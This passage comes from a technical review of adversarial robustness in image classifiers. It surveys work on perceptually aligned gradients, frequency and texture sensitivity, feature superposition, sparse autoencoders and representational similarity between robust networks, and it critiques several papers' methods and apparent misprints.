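If robust training produces aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients might produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without using any perturbed images in training. Let f_t(x) be the network's score for class t and g_t(x) a target direction that should make the image x look more like that class. Their loss is

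cross-entropy + λ · Σ_t [1 − cos(∇_x f_t(x), g_t(x))]

The cosine compares only the directions of the two vectors, so the penalty does not shrink the gradient. Direction alone can greatly affect robustness. In a linear classifier, for example, multiplying the weights and the constant by the same number does not change the distance to the decision boundary.

Good target directions are hard to find. The simplest choice was the direction from the image x to an arbitrary training image of class t. A more principled choice came from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. To do this, it estimates how to change an image to make it more probable. Ganz and colleagues took this estimate for images of class t and subtracted the estimate for images in general. By Bayes' rule, the difference is the direction in which class t becomes more probable.

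The experiments used a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others. The robust accuracies below were measured on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | l_2, radius 0.5 | l_infinity, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, aligned with one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
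| ResNet-18, aligned with diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial, l_2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial, l_infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Transformer, standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Transformer, aligned with one image per class | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| Transformer, aligned with diffusion model | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| Transformer, adversarial, l_2 | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
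| Transformer, adversarial, l_infinity | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

Alignment with the diffusion model gave the ResNet-18 most of the l_2 robustness that adversarial training did, but lowered clean accuracy more. Raising λ increased both alignment and robustness. On the transformer, the same method did much better than adversarial training against l_2 attacks and raised clean accuracy. However, these transformers were trained only on CIFAR-10, which is small for such a flexible architecture. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped partly by limiting overfitting, so the comparison may not hold for transformers with more training data.

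It is also unclear how much the robustness depends on the gradients being meaningful to people. The direction from a picture of a frog to an arbitrary picture of a truck is a crude guide to what makes something look like a truck, yet using it as a target gave the ResNet-18 46.6% robust accuracy in the l_2 ball. Replacing a noisy gradient with almost any smooth, image-like one may be enough to produce part of the robustness. The transformer gained far less from this target.

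The link between aligned gradients and robustness extends beyond classification. In *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Sandoval-Segura (2022) found aligned gradients in adversarially trained segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, and used these gradients to fill in missing regions. But he concluded, partly from Aggarwal and colleagues' results, that aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness.

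### Robustness off the image manifold

One explanation for aligned gradients starts from how rare natural images are among all possible combinations of pixel values, most of which look like static. Researchers often picture natural images as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Some small changes to an image stay on this surface and produce other plausible images, while the rest leave it.

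Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed that gradients look meaningful when a network is much less sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. The connection follows from a short calculation. Under very small random noise u, a class score f changes by about ∇f·u. If the noise is normal with variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². For the part of the noise that leaves the manifold, u_off, only the matching part of the gradient counts:

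E[(∇f·u_off)²] / E[(∇f·u)²] = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

If off-manifold noise causes only 5% of the total squared change, then only 5% of the gradient's squared length comes from off-manifold directions. The rest of the gradient turns the image into another plausible image, which is why it would look recognizable.

Srinivas and colleagues point to the classification loss to explain why robust training favours one set of directions, even though the l_p constraint applies to all of them alike. The training images lie on the manifold, so a network must respond to some changes along it to tell the classes apart. Responding to changes off the manifold does not help it classify those images, so robust training can remove that sensitivity without raising the classification loss. Tanner and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in linear classifiers, where defending directions that carried no information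 about the label did not reduce accuracy.

To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of robust training. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They also measured how closely the gradients resembled a diffusion model's estimates of how to make an image more probable. As robust training became stronger, the networks passed through three stages:

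- With weak robust training, the networks were accurate but more sensitive off the manifold than along it, and their gradients looked like noise.
- At intermediate strengths, sensitivity off the manifold had fallen while sensitivity along it had hardly changed. The gradients were most like the diffusion model's here.
- With excessive robust training, sensitivity along the manifold fell too. Accuracy dropped sharply and the gradients became less like the diffusion model's.

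These stages fit Aggarwal and colleagues' results, in which a small training radius was enough to align the gradients and clean accuracy barely fell.

Even a plausible change to an image, such as a different background, may have nothing to do with its class. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the signal, the part of the image that carries information about the label, from the distractor, which carries none. They proved that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie entirely in the signal. They also added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

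The explanation is incomplete. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training makes networks insensitive to changes off the manifold and offer supporting measurements, but they do not prove it rigorously. The manifold's directions and the diffusion model's gradients are both estimates from other neural networks.

### What the pictures cannot show

A gradient that looks meaningful to a person does not measure how the network reaches its decision. Rescaling the gradient for display removes its size, which partly determines whether a small perturbation can change the prediction. Aggarwal and colleagues' networks with training radii of 1/255 and 8/255 both had gradients that followed the objects, but their robust accuracies at 8/255 were 4.5% and 47.4%, respectively.

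There is also no single correct picture to compare a gradient with. Ganz and colleagues note that countless changes would make an image look more like a given class, and they judged alignment by looking at the results. Srinivas and colleagues recall that judging by appearance has misled researchers before, encouraging explanation methods whose striking pictures did not depend on the network's behaviour. A convincing picture is also weak evidence of accuracy, since the network that generated Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate.

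Images made with a large perturbation radius can also fail to reveal a network's weaknesses at a small radius, so the large perturbations that make a cat look like a dog are a poor guide to the small ones an attacker would use. Crawford and colleagues found that successful attacks on an adversarially trained network exploit flaws peculiar to that network far more often at 8/255 than at 32/255.

The pictures can still reveal an undesirable feature. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier on images of horses and zebras with l_infinity-bounded perturbations. Using it to turn zebras into horses did not work as expected, because the network appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. Even if the result had been a plausible horse, the network could also have been relying on the sky.

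### Sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns

A more direct test is to change one kind of information in the image and measure the effect on accuracy. Any image is a sum of waves, with low spatial frequencies making up gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies making up fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The waves had an l_2 norm of 4, eight times the usual radius.

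The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network far more robust to high frequencies but slightly less robust to the lowest ones. Training with random noise had much the same effect. In a second test, Yin and colleagues added noise restricted to a band of frequencies. The standard network's error rate was less than half that of either of the other two networks for noise in the lowest band, but much higher than theirs for high-frequency noise. Correspondingly, adversarial perturbations had more of their strength in low frequencies after adversarial training.

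High frequencies carry useful information. When Yin and colleagues removed all but the highest frequencies from ImageNet photographs, the remaining patterns were almost invisible to people, but a network trained and tested on them was still about 50% accurate. This is independent evidence that images contain predictive features people do not notice, and it suggests that adversarial training discards some useful information along with the fragile patterns.

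These measurements are closely related to the gradient pictures, because for a very small wave, the change in the loss is the gradient's component along that wave. A network that is sensitive to high frequencies therefore has a gradient full of fine detail, which looks like noise. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) used this relation to measure sensitivity from the gradient. It found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method.

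However, frequency does not fully explain robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

### Shape and texture

People recognise objects mainly by shape, whereas standard convolutional networks rely heavily on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) demonstrated this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. For example, the networks classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, while people recognised it as a cat.

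Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether adversarial training changes this preference. They used style transfer, which repaints a picture in the style of another, to destroy most of the texture in test images while keeping the overall shapes. All the networks were ResNet-18s, and none saw such images in training. Because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, Zhang and Zhu also included a deliberately undertrained standard network. The figures below for repainted images count only images that the network classified correctly in their original form.

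| Training | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, repainted | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.32% | 16.83% | 72.02% | 7.25% |
| Standard, undertrained | 69.04% | 9.75% | 60.35% | 7.16% |
| Adversarial, l_infinity, 1/255 | 79.11% | 22.07% | 69.42% | 18.31% |
| Adversarial, l_infinity, 8/255 | 66.41% | 19.75% | 54.42% | 18.81% |

Adversarially trained networks did better than standard networks on the repainted images, by a large margin on Tiny ImageNet and a modest one on Caltech-256. The undertrained network's results show that lower clean accuracy does not account for the difference. Adversarially trained networks therefore depend less on texture than standard networks do, but they still failed on more than three quarters of the repainted images, so they are far from recognising objects by shape alone.

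As with the gradients, the smallest training radius was enough. The Tiny ImageNet network trained at 1/255 did about as well on repainted images as the one trained at 8/255, even though its robust accuracy under Zhang and Zhu's PGD attack was only 0.18%.

In another test, Zhang and Zhu pushed every pixel value towards 0 or 1, which removes much of the texture but keeps the outlines. Adversarially trained networks again lost less accuracy, and in this test the more robust networks did better. Neither test completely isolates shape from texture, which Zhang and Zhu acknowledge is impossible.

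*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that the hidden neurons of adversarially trained networks favoured neither shape nor texture strongly, even though the networks' answers favoured shape. Most of the neurons were generalists that responded to simple, low-level features.

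## How many features a network stores and how they overlap

Many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated patterns. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Overlap may make a network easier to attack, because a perturbation along one feature's direction also changes the apparent strength of the features that overlap with it. If overlap is a main source of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce either the overlap or the number of stored features. Adversarial training does both in small artificial networks, but the evidence from image classifiers is mixed.

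### Superposition and interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a layer's representation h as a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = a_1v_1 + … + a_kv_k

Here a_i is the strength of feature i in the input and v_i is its direction, which we can take to have length 1. If the directions are all perpendicular, the component of h along v_j is exactly a_j, so a later layer can read off each feature without error. A layer with m neurons has room for only m perpendicular directions. If it stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and the component along v_j becomes

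a_j + Σ_(i≠j) a_i (v_i·v_j)

The sum is interference, a false signal that the other features add to feature j. The overlap v_i·v_j is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones.

A layer can tolerate interference between features if they are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Few features are then active at once, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove a small false signal. High-dimensional spaces also help, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

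Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that compressed five features into two neurons and then reconstructed them. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Antipodal pairs cause little interference because when one feature is present, the other's reading is negative, and the ReLU sets negative readings to zero.

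### How small changes add up

Sparsity protects a network from chance combinations of features, but an attacker can choose the combination. Suppose a layer stores 100 features, and 99 of them overlap a target feature by 0.2, some positively and some negatively. The attacker may change the feature strengths by a total l_2 length of 0.3. Changing only the target moves its reading by 0.3. The attacker can instead spread the change evenly over the other 99 features, giving each change the same sign as that feature's overlap. Each feature then changes by only 0.3/√99, or about 0.03, and adds about 0.006 to the target's reading, for a total of about 0.6.

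| Push of l_2 length 0.3 | Change in the target's reading |
|---|---|
| On the target alone | 0.30 |
| Spread over the 99 others, with matching signs | 0.60 |
| Best combination of all 100 | 0.67 |
| In a random direction | typically 0.07 |

As in Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures, many tiny contributions cancel on clean inputs and add up under attack.

An overlap of 0.2 is realistic for 100 features in 20 neurons, because no arrangement of 100 directions in 20 dimensions has a root-mean-square overlap below √(80/(20 × 99)), or about 0.20. If a layer of m neurons stores k features as directions of length 1, the best l_2 push moves a feature's reading by a root-mean-square, over features, of at least √(k/m) times the length of the push. This factor is 2.24 for 100 features in 20 neurons and 1.22 for 30 features.

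The example lets the attacker change the features directly, but a real attacker can change only the pixels. The earlier layers determine which combinations of features a small change to the image can produce.

### Whether superposition makes a network vulnerable

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on an artificial network with 100 input features and 20 hidden units. The network computes h = Wx and reconstructs its input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). It doesn't classify inputs, so an attack does damage by making the reconstruction worse.

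They measured superposition as the number of features per unit, using the sum of the squared weights to count the stored features. The sum approximates this count because the column of W has a length of about 1 for a stored feature and close to zero for a dropped one. Their printed formula divides the sum by 100, the number of features, which would rarely give a value above 1. But they treat values above 1 as the sign of superposition, so the divisor must be 20, the number of units.

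Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by training 30 networks on data of different sparsity, from features present in every input to features present in one input in ten. Networks trained on sparser data stored more features per unit and were more vulnerable to an l_2 attack with a radius of 10% of the average input length. The correlation between features per unit and vulnerability was about 0.99 for an attack that Elhage and colleagues had designed for such networks. Vulnerability to the first attack dipped where the features formed antipodal pairs.

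This experiment changes the data along with the amount of superposition, so sparsity itself might affect vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis expect any such effect to work against their result, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for a perturbation to pass through.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied the number of classes instead. Their network receives one group of inputs per class and must say which group has the largest sum, after compressing all the inputs into a few hidden units. The correct answer can be recalculated after an attack, which avoids any doubt about whether the label still applies. With as many hidden units as classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one. Robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes per unit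 rose:

| Hidden units | One class per unit | Two per unit | Three per unit | Four per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The overlaps also determine which perturbation an attack uses. Stevinson and colleagues proved that the best l_2 perturbation for raising class t's score above class s's changes each input in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_t − w_s, the difference between the two class directions. The perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random directions.

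For example, three classes could share two hidden units, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). If class 3 lies between them at (0.71, 0.71), an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the inputs for class 3, because class 3 overlaps equally with both classes and the effects cancel. If class 3 lies at (0.71, −0.71), the same attack changes the inputs for class 3 more than those for class 1 or class 2. Both networks store three features in two units, so the number of features per unit does not determine how an attack works. The dip in vulnerability for antipodal pairs also suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

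The same attacks work best on networks whose features overlap in the same way. Only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another when the training data left the arrangement of features free, compared with 98% when correlations between the inputs gave every network nearly the same arrangement. Shared overlaps could therefore contribute to the transfer of adversarial examples, alongside the shared non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

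Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, when this layer had two units for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of the eight classes not involved in it, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was 0.16.

However, the wider layer hardly made the network more robust. The average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and clean accuracy rose from about 58% to 89%, but robust accuracy at an l_infinity radius of 2/255 only rose from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that a general lack of capacity does not explain the vulnerability. It is also evidence that removing most of the overlap in the last layer does little to prevent attacks. An attacker may exploit overlaps in earlier layers or a different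 weakness. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They used only standard training in these experiments and left the effect of adversarial training to future work.

### What adversarial training removes in artificial networks

Gorton and Lewis studied that effect by training their artificial networks on equal parts clean and perturbed inputs. At the same data sparsity, the adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per unit and resisted attacks better. In one pair of networks they examined closely, different features overlapped about twice as much on average in the non-robust network as in the robust one. An attack on the non-robust network activated many overlapping features at once, while an attack on the robust network activated only about as many features as a clean input did.

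The general arrangement of the features stayed similar, but the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per unit, so training may also have changed which features overlap. A network that stores fewer features can use less information, which may be one cause of lower clean accuracy.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposed that adversarial training drops non-robust features, so the network has fewer to store. To test this, Elimadi used the same kind of network but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested. The network with standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

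The choice of 6.0 and 0.2 largely determines this outcome. The attack radius is 10% of the average input length, and the strong features account for almost all of that length. The published code for generating the data gives approximately these values:

| Sparsity of the data | Attack radius | Length needed to erase all weak features present | Smallest strong feature present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 1.4 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
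| 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.4 |

An attacker can erase every weak feature in a typical input with a perturbation of about half the allowed length, but cannot erase even one strong feature. Storing a weak feature lowers the squared error by at most 0.04 when the feature is present, while an attacker who puts the whole perturbation on that feature can raise the squared error by roughly 0.9 to 1.9. Under these conditions, a network that minimises the error under attack should drop the weak features.

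The experiment shows that training finds this solution and removes the features rather than just shrinking them. It cannot show what happens to features whose strength is close to the attack radius, where the outcome is harder to predict. Elimadi acknowledges that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio of the two strengths. The features are non-robust only by analogy with Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because the networks reconstruct their input instead of predicting labels.

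In another of Elimadi's experiments, all 100 features had the same distribution, so none was designed to be non-robust. Adversarial training still dropped more features than standard training at four sparsity levels, which were chosen because the difference was consistent there. Something other than a feature's strength must explain this result.

Interference between features is a possible explanation, and Elimadi reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the stored ones. The calculation is doubtful because the paper gives the interference matrix as WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden units. Measuring overlaps between features requires WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. This may only be a misprint, since the reported averages are for features.

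A more serious problem is that Elimadi normalises the weights before computing the overlaps. A feature counts as dropped if its column of W is shorter than 0.01. If normalising means rescaling each column to length 1, the dropped features' columns are scaled up too, and their overlaps are then a poor measure of the interference in the actual network.

For stored features, the overlaps with all other features added up to about −1. Elimadi takes this as a sign of antipodal pairs, but any arrangement whose directions sum to zero gives the same total. In a pentagon, for example, each feature has two overlaps of 0.31 and two of −0.81, which also add up to −1.

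### Sparse autoencoders and robust ImageNet networks

In an image classifier, nobody knows the true features in advance, so researchers have to estimate them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of one layer. It turns the activations h into a code z that has more entries than the layer has neurons, then reconstructs h from the code:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), h ≈ z_1d_1 + … + z_Dd_D

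Training adjusts the directions d_1, …, d_D to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most entries of z at zero. One method minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the l_1 norm of z. Another, called TopK, keeps only the k largest entries. If the layer stores sparse features in superposition, the learned directions should resemble those features. However, an autoencoder can split one feature into several, merge several into one or produce features that the network does not use.

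Gorton and Lewis trained TopK sparse autoencoders, with k set to 8, 16 or 32, on an ImageNet network with standard training and on others adversarially trained with l_2 radii of 1, 3 and 5. For each k, the autoencoders had lower reconstruction error on the more robust networks, so Gorton and Lewis inferred that these networks had less superposition.

The paper describes the networks as ResNet-18s, but the four layer widths it gives, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, belong to a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong. This leaves the number of features in each autoencoder uncertain by a factor of four, since each had eight features per neuron, but it does not affect the comparison between training radii as long as all the networks had the same architecture.

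Lower error also may not mean less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another change in the network that would lower the error, but adversarial training may simply make the activations less varied, since it removes much of a network's sensitivity to fine detail. A few features could then describe each image's activations more accurately, even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

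A second test counted the autoencoder features active on each input. In the last of the four stages, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while single-step FGSM raised it only to 128. In the third stage, PGD raised it from 73 to 101. One would expect such increases if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also need more features to describe unfamiliar activations, whatever their cause.

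A preliminary experiment by Stevinson and colleagues partly answers this objection. They passed the activations of attacked images through autoencoders inserted into a different network, a large vision transformer. The attacks alone reduced accuracy to 0%, and inserting an autoencoder raised it to only 1–2% in three of the four layers tested and to 11% in the last. The autoencoder features therefore preserved most of what made the attacks succeed.

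### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but reached a different conclusion. For each autoencoder feature, they computed its share p_i of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

The effective number of features, F, is 4 when four features have equal shares of the activation. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and count a result above 1 as superposition. They tested the measure on 100 artificial networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, and its correlation with reference values calculated from the weights was 0.94.

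They then applied it to adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. They varied the networks' width and the number of classes.

| Network and task | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two classes | rise, up to twofold |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | fall by up to 60%, mostly in early layers |
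| One hidden layer of 8 units, MNIST | fall, for any number of classes |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, MNIST | rise, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | fall by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | rise, up to fourfold |
| The same deep layers at a quarter of the width | almost no change |

Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training's effect on the number of features depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. Training reduces the number when capacity is scarce, but with abundant capacity the network can add features that help it resist attacks. Some results do not fit this pattern neatly. With three classes, mild adversarial training raised the count and stronger training lowered it, and some networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three.

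The strength of the adversarial training is unclear. Bereska and colleagues give radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 without naming the norm. On MNIST, these are plausible l_infinity radii, and an attack with 40 steps of 0.01 can reach all of them. On CIFAR-10, an l_infinity radius of 0.1 would be more than three times the usual 8/255. The attack there took ten steps of 2/255, a total of 0.078, so it could not reach even a radius of 0.1 when starting from the unperturbed image. The same is true for an l_2 ball if each step has an l_2 length of 2/255.

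The reported growth rates on CIFAR-10 do not fit these radii either. In a ResNet-18 of double width, the number of effective features rose by nearly 80 times its starting value per unit of radius. At that rate, a radius of 0.3 would give a 25-fold increase, far more than the fourfold maximum reported for the deep layers at standard width. An l_infinity radius of 8/255 would give a 3.5-fold increase, and the step size would also make sense. The CIFAR-10 networks may therefore have been trained with adversarial perturbations of ordinary strength, and the radii misreported. The direction of the change in feature count is more reliable than its rate per unit of radius.

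### Why the results differ

The difference in measures could account for much of the conflict. Gorton and Lewis measured how accurately a few features can reconstruct the activations for one input. Bereska and colleagues measured how evenly activation is spread over the features across many inputs. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features, and each appears alone in one of every 1,000 images. A single feature is enough to reconstruct each image's activations, but the effective count across all the images is 1,000. Adversarial training could therefore lower the reconstruction error and raise the effective count in the same network.

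Neither measure directly gives the overlap between features. Bereska and colleagues report changes relative to each network's starting value, so a fourfold rise need not involve superposition. For example, if a layer of 512 neurons went from 100 effective features to 400, it would still have fewer than one per neuron. They also estimated the growth rates from clean and perturbed inputs combined. Attacks can activate additional features, so part of the increase might come from the attack rather than from a change in the network, although the difference between clean and perturbed inputs was sometimes negligible.

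The choice of layer explains less of the disagreement. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers had fewer effective features after adversarial training, which agrees with Gorton and Lewis. But they also trained autoencoders on deep layers and reported lower error in the more robust networks without noting an exception.

Capacity has the best direct evidence. Bereska and colleagues varied the width of a ResNet-18 while keeping the dataset and the measure the same, and the rise in its deep layers disappeared as the network became narrower. Capacity could also explain why the two sets of results differ. The artificial networks had to fit 100 features into 20 units, and the ImageNet networks had to distinguish 1,000 classes, so a reduction would be expected in both. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 has 512 neurons in its last representation and only ten classes to distinguish, which leaves plenty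 of room for additional features. However, the ResNet-18 trend is based on only four widths, and neither group applied both measures to the same networks.

If the capacity explanation is right, a network could become robust while storing as many features as before, or more, as long as small changes to the image cannot alter many of the features' activations in a harmful combination.

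## Similarity between robust networks and transfer to new tasks

Researchers have compared robust networks with one another because adversarial training might rule out so many solutions that every network ends up with nearly the same representation. If so, findings about one robust network would apply to the others. A related question is whether a robust network's representation is useful for tasks it was not trained on.

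### Measuring similarity

Two networks can represent the same information differently. A feature may activate one neuron in the first network and twenty in the second, and the two layers may differ in width, so they can't be compared neuron by neuron. The most widely used measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), instead measures how far images with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

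To compute it, run the same N images through both networks and collect the activations of one layer from each in the matrices R and R′, with one row per image and one column per neuron. Subtract each column's mean from its entries. Then

CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖_F² / (‖RᵀR‖_F · ‖R′ᵀR′‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large if neurons in one network vary together with neurons in the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. An equivalent method is to take the dot product of every pair of images within each network, and then the cosine between the two resulting lists. Reordering the neurons, rotating the whole representation or multiplying it by a constant does not change the result.

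CKA can be high for networks that rely on different features, if those features tend to occur together. In the blog post *A better index of similarity*, Haydn Jones gives the example of one network with a neuron for cat ears and another with a neuron for cat tails. Suppose 50 of 100 test pictures show cats, all with visible ears and 45 with visible tails. With one neuron per network, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons, which is 0.82 here.

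Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, addressed this with the method Ilyas and colleagues had used to rebuild training images, always starting from a picture of a different class. When a network that relies on tails is used to rebuild a cat from a picture of a toucan, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail. A network that relies on ears will not respond to this image as it does to a cat, so CKA between the two networks on such images is low.

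On ordinary ImageNet photographs, CKA between nine architectures averaged 0.67. On the rebuilt images it was much lower, but increased as the networks became more robust. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture.

### Shared invariances

At about the same time, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) published a closely related measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. For each image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until network A gives it almost the same representation as x. Network A is then nearly invariant to the difference between the two inputs. To find out whether network B shares this invariance, they compute the CKA between B's representations of the original and constructed images. The result depends on which network they used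 to construct the images.

They trained pairs of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, with an l_2 radius of 1 for adversarial training.

| Training of the pair | CKA on ordinary images | Shared invariance, each direction | Worst case, each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.97 | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.09, 0.06 |
| Both adversarial | 0.94 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.10, 0.08 |
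| One of each | 0.54 | 0.51, 0.41 | 0.07, 0.05 |

On ordinary images, the two standard networks look slightly more alike than the two robust ones. But the constructed images show that the standard networks ignore different changes. When Nanda and colleagues made the images for one standard network, the other predicted the same class for only 35–52% of them, compared with about 90% for the robust pair. In the mixed pair, the first figure is for images made with the robust network. The standard network was more invariant to changes the robust network ignores (0.51) than the robust network was to changes the standard one ignores (0.41).

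In the last column, the search keeps A's representation fixed while pushing B's as far away as possible. Almost no similarity remains, even between robust networks. The search is not confined to an l_p ball around the image, so there is no reason to expect adversarial training to protect against it. Two robust networks therefore share most of the invariances that a random search finds, but each also has many of its own.

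Adversarial training also raised shared invariance between different architectures and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Shared invariance declined towards the later layers in standard networks but stayed high in all layers of adversarially trained networks.

However, the similarity between robust networks depends on the training method. Nanda and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with two variants, TRADES and MART. The three networks had similar clean and robust accuracy, but their shared invariance was generally only about 0.5. The match was closer between ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. Networks can thus reach similar robustness in the l_p ball with different invariances, which is hard to reconcile with a single universal representation.

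### Networks trained without labels

*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) extended the comparison to other learning schemes. In contrastive learning, a network learns without labels to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image and different representations to different images. Supervised contrastive learning also treats images of the same class as similar. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks given standard training under either scheme, or under ordinary supervised learning, represented clean and perturbed images very differently. After adversarial training, the two representations were very similar under all three schemes.

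Ghofrani and colleagues describe this as convergence towards a universal set of representations, but their CKA comparisons are between layers of the same network. These comparisons show that each robust network represents a perturbed image much as it represents the original. Three networks could all do this and still represent images differently from one another.

They also found that different layers of the same network became more alike after adversarial training. Cianfarani et al. (2022) likewise report in *Understanding Robust Learning Through the Lens of Representation Similarities* that the layers of robust networks are less specialised, and that overfitting during robust training mainly affects the deeper layers.

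### Similar representations, different predictions

If robust networks were strictly universal, they would also make the same predictions. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this on seven convolutional architectures, with l_2 training radii of up to 3 on ImageNet and up to 1 on CIFAR-10. Average agreement on ordinary images, meaning the share for which two networks predict the same class, fell as the training radius grew.

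Differences in accuracy limit how often two networks can agree, but this limit explains little of the result. A standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had ImageNet accuracies of 69.8% and 75.8%, so they could agree on at most 94% of images. At a radius of 3, their accuracies were 53.1% and 62.8%, which still allows 90% agreement. Observed agreement was well below such limits. Lower accuracy can also reduce agreement because two networks that both misclassify an image can predict different wrong classes. Relative to the range that the accuracies allow, agreement rose, although Klabunde and colleagues consider the bottom of that range unrealistic.

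They then checked whether the high similarity of representations was peculiar to CKA, by adding three other measures:

- Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains.
- Jaccard similarity compares each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks. If six neighbours are the same, the score is 6/14, because the two lists contain 14 different images.
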